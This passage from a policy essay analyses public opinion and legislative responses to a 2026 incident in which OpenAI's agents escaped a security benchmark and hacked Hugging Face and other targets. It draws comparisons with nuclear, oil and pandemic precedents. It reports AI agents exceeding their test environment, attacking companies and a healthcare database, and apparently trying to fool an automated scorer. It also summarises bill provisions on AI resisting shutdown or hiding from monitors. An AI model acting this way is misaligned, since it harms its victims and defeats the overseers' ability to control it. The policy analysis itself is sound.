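n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) × (1 − r²) / d²

Here p is the share who gave that answer before the incident, and r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual standards for statistical significance and for the chance of detecting a real effect. For a 5-point change from 50%, with no earlier answers to use (r = 0), n is about 1,570. Annenberg measured a correlation of 0.64 between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country, which lowers n to about 930. The true requirement would be somewhat higher, because pollsters must weight some answers more heavily than others to make a sample representative.

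Nobody knows when an incident will occur, so the interviews would have to continue every week and would total nearly 50,000 a year. This would be expensive but possible. The Nationscape project interviewed more than 6,000 Americans a week for about a year and a half around the 2020 election.

The questions should measure belief, salience and policy support separately. To measure belief, interviewers could ask people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from 0 to 100, which can show changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss. To measure salience, they could ask people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. Questions about policy should mention a drawback of the policy. The researchers should also ask about something the incident shouldn't affect, such as noise from data centres. If those answers change as much as the others in the same week, the incident probably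 didn't cause the changes.

Even this design would isolate the incident's effect only for the first week or two. Later interviews could show whether the change in opinion lasted, but by then other events would also have affected everyone's answers. Researchers can learn more about how long such changes last by studying accidents that happened long ago.

### After nuclear accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 had a large effect on American opinion. In polls by CBS News and The New York Times, approval of building more nuclear power plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, though some of that fall may have happened before the accident. Other surveys showed a partial recovery within months, followed by a slow decline, and by the early 1980s opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters. Approval in the CBS series fell to 34% after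 the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 but had risen to 57% by 2008.

Fukushima, where three reactors melted down in March 2011, was a far worse accident, but it had little lasting effect on American opinion. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in the week before the disaster, and 57% did a year later. Immediately after the accident, CBS found that 43% approved of new plants, down 14 points from 2008. The two pollsters asked different questions, but their results together suggest that support fell only temporarily. Support in Gallup's series did drop below half in 2016, but no recent accident could explain it, and Gallup suggested low petrol prices as a reason.

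In Japan the change was larger and lasted much longer. Soon after the disaster, an international survey by the WIN-Gallup network found that 39% of respondents there supported nuclear power, while 62% said they had supported it before the disaster. The 62% figure is less reliable than an earlier poll would be, because people adjust what they remember to fit what they now think. But other polling confirms that the change lasted. Polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find more people in favour of restarting idle reactors than against it until February 2023.

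Two studies came closer to isolating Fukushima's effect. Visschers and Siegrist (2013) questioned the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before the accident and again right after it. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, but people who had trusted the industry more than others beforehand mostly still did. Goebel and colleagues (2015) used surveys already under way in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Germans became more worried about the environment, but their worry later declined, partly because their government had shut down the oldest reactors and promised to close the rest. So when a government acts quickly, it may reduce the fear that led people to support the action.

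These cases suggest that public reaction depends heavily on distance from the incident. Americans could see Fukushima as the result of a tsunami in Japan, while people in Japan had to decide whether to restart nearby reactors. An AI failure may not feel as distant, because the same model can run in every country at once. But the July breach resembled Americans' experience of Fukushima, since it happened on other people's computers and most of the public didn't notice it.

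### After the Uber death

The American motoring organisation AAA has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In late 2017, 63% said they would. In April 2018, a few weeks after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the figure was 73%. It was still 71% in January 2019, and by 2025 it had fallen to 61%.

A 10-point rise that lasted for most of a year is substantial, given that one person had died. The Uber crash might not account for all of it, because a Tesla using its driver-assistance system crashed in California five days later and killed its driver. Even after both deaths, fewer Americans said they would be afraid than in early 2017, when 78% did. The accidents interrupted a decline in fear, which resumed as the cars became more familiar.

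### Experiments with AI failures

Experimenters can rule out other causes of a change in opinion by randomly choosing who hears about a failure. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used this method with 24 short scenarios about an invented AI tool. Some participants read only how a person was using the tool and had to suggest what might go wrong, while others also read how it failed. Both groups said who should deal with the possible harms. Comparing their answers can show whether a concrete failure changes people's ideas about responsibility, though a paragraph about an invented product affects people much less than a real accident does.

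Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied whether people generalise from one failure to others, which is closer to what a warning shot would test. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, people learned about a mistake by a government algorithm or by a human official. In one example, they learned about a mistake over disability benefits in one American state and judged how likely a similar mistake was in another. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the human's, because they thought algorithms were more alike than people are.

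This helps explain why one company's accident could damage trust in the whole industry. Such a loss of trust is partly reasonable, because two agents running on the same model share its faults. But the participants generalised from one benefits system to another, which is a much smaller step than from a blackout to human extinction. Someone could decide after the blackout that every grid operator's agent is unreliable and still think it absurd that AI might kill everyone.

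The Harvard talk addressed that longer step directly, and its effect depended on how much people already knew. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The talk had no comparison group, and people who have just heard an argument may not hold the same view a month later. But if accidents work the same way, they will mostly persuade people who haven't thought much about AI, and by late 2026 most Americans had already heard a good deal about it.

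## How politicians compete over an incident

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most Americans already wanted the government to regulate AI. Public support therefore does little to explain which bills members of Congress proposed afterwards, or why they had passed none by early December. The second half of 2026 offers a test of three political science theories about how governments behave after disasters and scandals.

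### What the theories predict

John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and described three mostly separate streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. In the proposal stream, specialists draft and revise ideas for years, often before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone has to attach the proposal to the problem before the window closes. Kingdon's theory predicts that after an AI accident lawmakers will mostly promote bills they already had, even if those bills fit the accident badly, and that nothing will pass while the politics are hostile.

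Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies what he called focusing events. These are sudden and uncommon, they do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. The timing matters because powerful groups have no time to prepare their response. Birkland expected such an event to push its subject up the political agenda. Groups that want change use it to recruit allies, and groups that benefit from the existing rules try to make it look minor. He did not expect the extra attention always to produce a law.

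In a 2009 article on "crisis exploitation", Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell described how politicians compete to define how serious an event is and who caused it. A government can deny that anything important has happened, ask everyone to rally behind existing policy, or use the event to justify a change it already wanted. The opposition will try to trace the event to the government's choices. Defenders of existing policy resist change if they can, and otherwise offer a small reform to avoid a large one. Based on 15 cases, the three researchers suggested that leaders escape blame more easily when the cause seems to lie outside their control.

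Kingdon's theory is hard to disprove because anyone can look back at a new law and say a window must have been open. The dates on the bills provide a stricter test of his claim about proposals.

### Which bills existed before the breach

Two days after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. The bill's text existed before the attack became public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped the afternoon of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

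An earlier episode is more likely to have prompted the drafting of the bill. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both events in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and complained that the department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop the Anthropic models. California's legislature had already passed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

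Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced his Secure AI Development Act on the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) previewed the bill as part of a package on data centres, jobs and security that he was making central to his re-election campaign. The article did not mention the breach. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to an advanced model at least 21 days before release, or pay fines of at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the agency could offer advice but could not block the release or order changes. Testing before release would have done little about the July breach, because most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The bill would also leave incident reporting voluntary.

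The FRONTIER Act has the clearest history. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It included safety plans, outside audits and incident reports for the largest developers. They later put those provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets the commerce secretary suspend work on a model. Published summaries of the June draft do not mention this power, so the sponsors may have added it later. OpenAI's announcement is unlikely to have prompted the addition, because this part of the bill runs to about 16 pages and the text was stamped the morning after the announcement.

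| Proposal | Main effect | Earliest known version | Older than OpenAI's announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal tests before release | Autumn 2025 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | 4 June 2026 (draft) | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and shutdown orders | 13 July 2026 (draft) | Yes |
| Secure AI Development Act | Access for the National Security Agency before release | 21 July 2026 | Almost certainly |
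| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence | 3 September 2026 (announcement) | No, but the idea is |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | 9 September 2026 (announcement) | Apparently not |

The first bill in the table came from Senator Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make developers submit their most powerful models for testing by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The last, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, cites the Hugging Face breach and comes closest to being a new idea inspired by it. The dates therefore support Kingdon fairly well, but the breach may still have affected how many members took an interest in these bills. Support for the FRONTIER Act grew only modestly despite a summer of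 break-ins, from five cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it to 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

The Kill Switch Act applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer such technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that meet these tests would have to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

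- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

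After such an incident, the homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would then check that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court.

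Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger fine could quickly ruin it. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and might survive defying an order for some time.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gave two reasons the bill might not cover the breach Lieu cites to support it. The breach began during a test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

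The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the bill applies the third-party test to the company, and OpenAI sells many other models. A court could read "such technology" more narrowly, as requiring the company to offer the particular system that caused the incident. Even then, the bill would probably cover at least the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

The exclusion for testing is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI was running a security benchmark, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense. A regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this by specifying that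 a test loses its exemption when the system acts outside the test environment.

The bill might apply more clearly to what happened in May, when agents set up their first message board during training, because training is not obviously testing. If the activity that OpenAI staff noticed late that month counted as pursuing an unintended goal, a report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the attack.

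The shutdown power would not have helped in July, because the attack was over before anyone knew which system to stop. It would suit the imagined blackout better, since losses from a day without electricity for five million people could easily exceed $100 million. But the shift supervisor would have suspended the agent long before officials had consulted one another.

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the July breach more clearly. It would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, however little harm it caused and even if it happened during a test. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that developers would have to report any model that breaks out of its test environment. That seems right, although the bill does not define loss of control and officials might read the term more narrowly. Emergency orders could apply to models that a developer uses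 only internally, but they require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines with the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's incident-reporting law. An official would have struggled to show that the breach of Hugging Face's passwords posed such a risk.

### Who used the breach

Interest groups mobilised quickly, as Birkland would expect. On 27 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other companies announced an alliance to promote open security tools. Nvidia pointed out that Hugging Face had contained the attack with an open-weight model, while the government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The next day, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for an option to slow down automated AI development. On 31 July, watchdog groups asked Congress to investigate OpenAI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy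 Roundup*). Nvidia used the breach to argue against restrictions, while the watchdogs used it to argue for more oversight.

It is hard to tell how much attention the breach added, because Washington was already preoccupied with AI in June, when President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review. The export controls on Anthropic's models were probably the federal government's most forceful intervention of the year, and they followed no accident, only officials' worries about what the models could do. Democrats criticised the controls too. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a letter on 4 August in which five senators demanded to know how the government judged a model's risks.

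Further break-ins gave the bills' supporters more incidents to cite. On 6 August Lieu cited "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass his bill that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). On 15 September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, sent their leaders a letter urging Congress to respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". MeriTalk reports that they relied on the independent review of OpenAI's agents and also mentioned hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's agents. The signatories included Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan, who already had bills they wanted Congress to pass. They may well have believed both that the danger was real and that their own bills were the right response.

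### A resignation and a Senate bill

The most promising negotiation in the Senate may have had a different cause. On 10 September Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, unnamed people with knowledge of the talks said the work was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

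The timing fits, since he had resigned that same week. His warning was also easier to explain to a senator than a dispute about whether agents had been trying to fool an automated scorer. But people in a negotiation often have reasons to give reporters a simple, urgent story. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the bill "revived", which implies an earlier version existed. OpenAI was also lobbying for safety legislation that week.

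The resignation probably explains why the senators moved in September better than why they wanted a bill. It might have had much less effect without the break-ins. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and accused the company of neglecting safety, no comparable Senate deal followed. But if Semafor's sources were right, one person's public resignation did more to move Senate leaders than an attack on a company by 700 agents. The same sources thought the bill was the only realistic chance to pass AI safety legislation before the midterm elections, and Congress did not pass it.

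### Trump's answer

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slower pace, the president rejected the calls for new rules. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported. He also argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that restrictions would help China. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said the day before that Congress should not rush.

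In Boin and colleagues' terms, Trump was denying that there was a crisis. He could instead have blamed OpenAI, since his government had not run the test. But he had staked a good deal on the industry's growth, and admitting that its products were dangerous would have raised the question of why he had left it mostly unregulated.

The president's actions have not always matched his rhetoric. He had let officials force two Anthropic models off the market in June, and his administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. He may object less to controlling AI companies than to a law that tells him how to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders.

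Later in September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies accepted internal and external auditors of their safety work. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though it left open the possibility of regulation later. This is close to what the crisis-exploitation theory predicts, because a leader who could no longer ignore the issue offered a limited reform that required little of him. External auditors could still be useful, but a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can withdraw, and no regulator can fine it for doing so.

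### The midterms and the new majorities

The House left Washington after the week of 14 September and planned to return only after the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers, and will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Voters who cared about AI seem to have been thinking mostly of data centres, so the breach probably contributed little to the result. In Kingdon's theory, an election can change the politics for unrelated reasons and still open a window for a problem that arose months earlier, as long as people still regard it as a problem.

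Congress has only a limited opportunity to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. Trump can also veto a bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats if everyone votes. Bills that the current Congress doesn't finish expire on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

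Several of those sponsors will have more influence by then. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wanted his bill passed before the new Congress begins, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports and to cover AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

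More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and tell Congress. This could be valuable after the next incident, when the only early account might otherwise come from the developer. But the caucus has no power of its own to demand a developer's logs.

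### What the disputes are about

The risk of losing the American lead to China is the most effective argument against strict rules, because even some people who fear AI accept it. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act try to avoid the argument by describing control as an advantage. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". This reply works for a requirement that companies be able to shut a system down, which burdens them little while the system functions properly, but less well for a pause, which delays them even if nothing has gone wrong.

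Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, divides people who otherwise agree. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against including a ban on state AI laws in a budget bill (Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws he considered onerous, which angered Democrats and some Republicans, including Florida's governor (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Lieu would reject a federal standard that limits how strict state laws can be, and wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. On 19 November Trahan also proposed a federal minimum.

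A federal ceiling on state rules would not weaken every rule. California requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, while the FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody is hurt. The greater risk is that Congress passes a law after one accident, a second accident shows that the law left a gap, and states are barred from filling it. Companies reply, with some justification, that fifty different reporting systems would take up their safety staff's time.

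Congressional committees also compete for control of AI legislation. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered so much that up to eight House committees could have claimed part of it. They split it into 11 bills. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security. A single AI committee might be faster, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority, and Senate Democrats had not agreed on one either.

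The AI industry funds both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI itself lobbied Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules. An incident can make some regulation look inevitable, and a company may then do better to help write it than to oppose it. Smaller developers could suspect the largest companies of supporting rules that only large companies can afford, though the thresholds in the Kill Switch Act and in much of the FRONTIER Act would exempt most small firms.

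Neither party is united on AI regulation. Johnson and Trump resisted legislation while Thune was negotiating a bill, and Hawley had wanted compulsory testing since 2025. Among Democrats, Warner opposes a moratorium on data centres. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new agency can oversee it. A future accident would probably strengthen both moderate and radical proposals, and their supporters might then disagree about whether to accept a moderate bill or wait for a stronger one.

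### Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Governments elsewhere faced a different choice, because the companies involved were American. The EU already had its AI Act, so after the July breach it mainly had to decide how to apply existing rules, but it was also relaxing some of them. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the act's requirements for high-risk systems, and legislators had largely settled the matter before OpenAI's disclosure. A government that has already legislated can respond to an incident faster, but it may also feel less need to do anything new.

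The United Kingdom's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The country relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, which has considerable expertise but tests models only when their developers agree. After an accident, the institute's staff might understand what had gone wrong sooner than officials in most other countries, if the developer let them see the evidence.

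Australia has the strongest domestic reason to act, since an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database there. Its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, then decided in December 2025 to rely mostly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. Boin and colleagues' theory suggests that ministers would find this incident fairly easy to exploit, because they can blame a foreign company. But they have less power over that company than Washington does. They can prosecute it or restrict its services in Australia, but they would need help to inspect a model on a server in another country. It is uncertain whether the hack will revive the 2024 proposal.

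Other governments were also worried about the United States. After the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Reuters reporting cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A day after the Reuters report, Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title. An official in Canberra or Brussels could reasonably want dangerous systems to have an off switch without wanting the US to be the only government that can use it.

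### What had become law by December

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal bills described here. AP reported on 4 December that members had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final law. In July, the House had voted 216 to 212 for a defence bill that would create a system for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon, but the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final version. At the federal level, developers were still working under a voluntary review process and a voluntary accord.

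The states had done more. Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law on 6 July, before the breach became public. California enacted two further laws in September. One requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so Kingdon's point about old proposals applies here too. The breach may have made California's governor more willing to sign them, but neither law contains the shutdown requirement he had vetoed two years earlier.

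The AI measures that had moved furthest in Congress since the elections had little to do with agents escaping control. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Later that month, after a security scandal at Nvidia, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. Several of those limits, too, came from bills members had already written.

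## When accidents have changed the rules

Congress passed no AI law in the four months after the July breach, but new rules in other fields have taken longer. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in 1989, and governments took more than five years to adopt an agreement on pandemics after COVID-19 emerged. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, but those treaties required them to do much less.

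| Event | Harm | Main rule | Time to rule | What was ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable health effects | Wider emergency planning in the US, and an industry inspection body | 9 months (inspection body); 17 months (planning rule) | A 1978 proposal for ten-mile planning zones |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | More skin cancer expected | Montreal Protocol | 28 months from publication | A framework treaty and a decade of research |
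| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months; disputed estimates of thousands later | Two conventions, on notification and assistance | 5 months | International guidelines with similar wording |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Severe damage to wildlife | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Liability bills from the 1970s and 1980s |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Perhaps 130 cancer deaths, plus deaths linked to the evacuation | Non-binding international action plan | 6 months | Voluntary standards and inspections |
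| COVID-19, 2020 | Millions of deaths | WHO Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years | International Health Regulations of 2005 |

The deadliest event in the table led to the slowest rule, and an accident with no detectable victims changed a whole industry. Differences in preparation explain this better than differences in harm, though how much each rule demanded also mattered.

### Three Mile Island

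In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. The staff thought the system was filling with water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray (NRC, *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*).

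That October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, utilities had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote them, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO inspects plants and compares their results, so a badly run utility has to answer to the others. Each utility had a strong reason to care how the others performed, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. But most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could easily admit mistakes to one another. AI companies would find that much harder because they compete for the same customers.

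After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC demanded better instruments and operator training, and put at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It also extended detailed emergency planning to about ten miles around each reactor, where Three Mile Island's plan had covered two. NRC's *Improving Licensee Emergency Preparedness* dates the staff's paper on the final planning rule to 3 June 1980. Several of these reforms had been authorised or recommended before the accident. The NRC authorised resident inspectors in 1977, and a government task force recommended ten-mile zones in December 1978.

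No treaty followed the Three Mile Island accident. It had harmed nobody abroad, and other countries could apply its lessons to their own reactors without a treaty. NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes* credits the accident with speeding up plans for the international safety review teams that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched in 1982. The teams visit a plant only when its government invites them.

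### Chernobyl and Fukushima

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 countries began drafting on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted them on 26 September. The treaty on notification took effect a month later and now has 136 parties (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*).

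The experts could finish in under four weeks because others had already done much of the work. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) had recommended that countries report any release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The notification convention uses the same phrase to define the accidents it covers. Soviet and American experts had both taken part in the meetings that produced the guidelines, but the guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet Union had stayed silent anyway. After the disaster, the convention made reporting a legal duty.

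The notification treaty requires only that a country promptly tell others when an accident may affect them, and say when, where and how it happened. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each country decides whether it can help. Neither treaty requires anyone to build safer reactors. The duty to notify doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), a reprint of the treaties, records that the five nuclear powers said they would apply it voluntarily to all their nuclear activities. Governments didn't adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it left most of the details to each country.

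Six months after the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed adding stricter design requirements to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. These might have forced owners of old reactors to pay for expensive improvements, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. In 2015 governments settled for a declaration of principles. Fukushima and Chernobyl received the same rating on the IAEA's severity scale, so severity can't explain why only Chernobyl led to new treaties. By 2011 countries already had a duty to notify one another of accidents, and the remaining proposals were more expensive.

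### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Industry fought restrictions for years. On 22 March 1985, governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Eight weeks later, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, mistakenly lists the Vienna treaty among the results of that discovery.

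The ozone hole may well have helped produce the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. However, scientists flew research aircraft through the hole that same month, and their strongest evidence that CFCs had caused it came out after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks. It also helped that the UN Environment Programme had spent years bringing governments together, and that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to accept limits and was working on substitutes. The protocol let governments tighten the limits as they learned more, and they soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

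COVID-19 followed earlier warnings, including the SARS outbreak of 2003, after which governments revised the International Health Regulations to require faster reporting of outbreaks. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and in December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a new treaty. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States. The treaty gives the World Health Organization no power to enforce it, and governments left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous germs to a later annex.

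Most of the rule changes after Covid-19 concern responding to an outbreak rather than preventing one. China banned the trade in wild land animals for food in February 2020, but nobody has settled whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Opponents of any preventive rule can therefore argue that it addresses the wrong cause. AI Impacts found in 2023 that the suspicion of a laboratory leak had led to no significant policy changes. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for experiments that could make germs more dangerous.

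### The Exxon Valdez

The Exxon Valdez spilt more than 10 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 made shipowners phase in double hulls, so that a tanker could tear its outer hull without losing its cargo. It also raised the limits on shipowners' liability and created a fund for cleaning up spills.

Congress had been considering oil liability bills since the 1970s, but the House and Senate disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The Exxon Valdez spill made further delay politically damaging, and several smaller spills over the next year kept up the pressure. The final act let states keep their stricter rules. Congress faces the same dispute over AI, and the oil case suggests that an accident can break such a deadlock in the states' favour. It also suggests that a country with a large market can act before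 there is a treaty. Foreign shipowners had to follow the American timetable for double hulls if they wanted to deliver oil there, and governments agreed on an international double-hull rule in 1992.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

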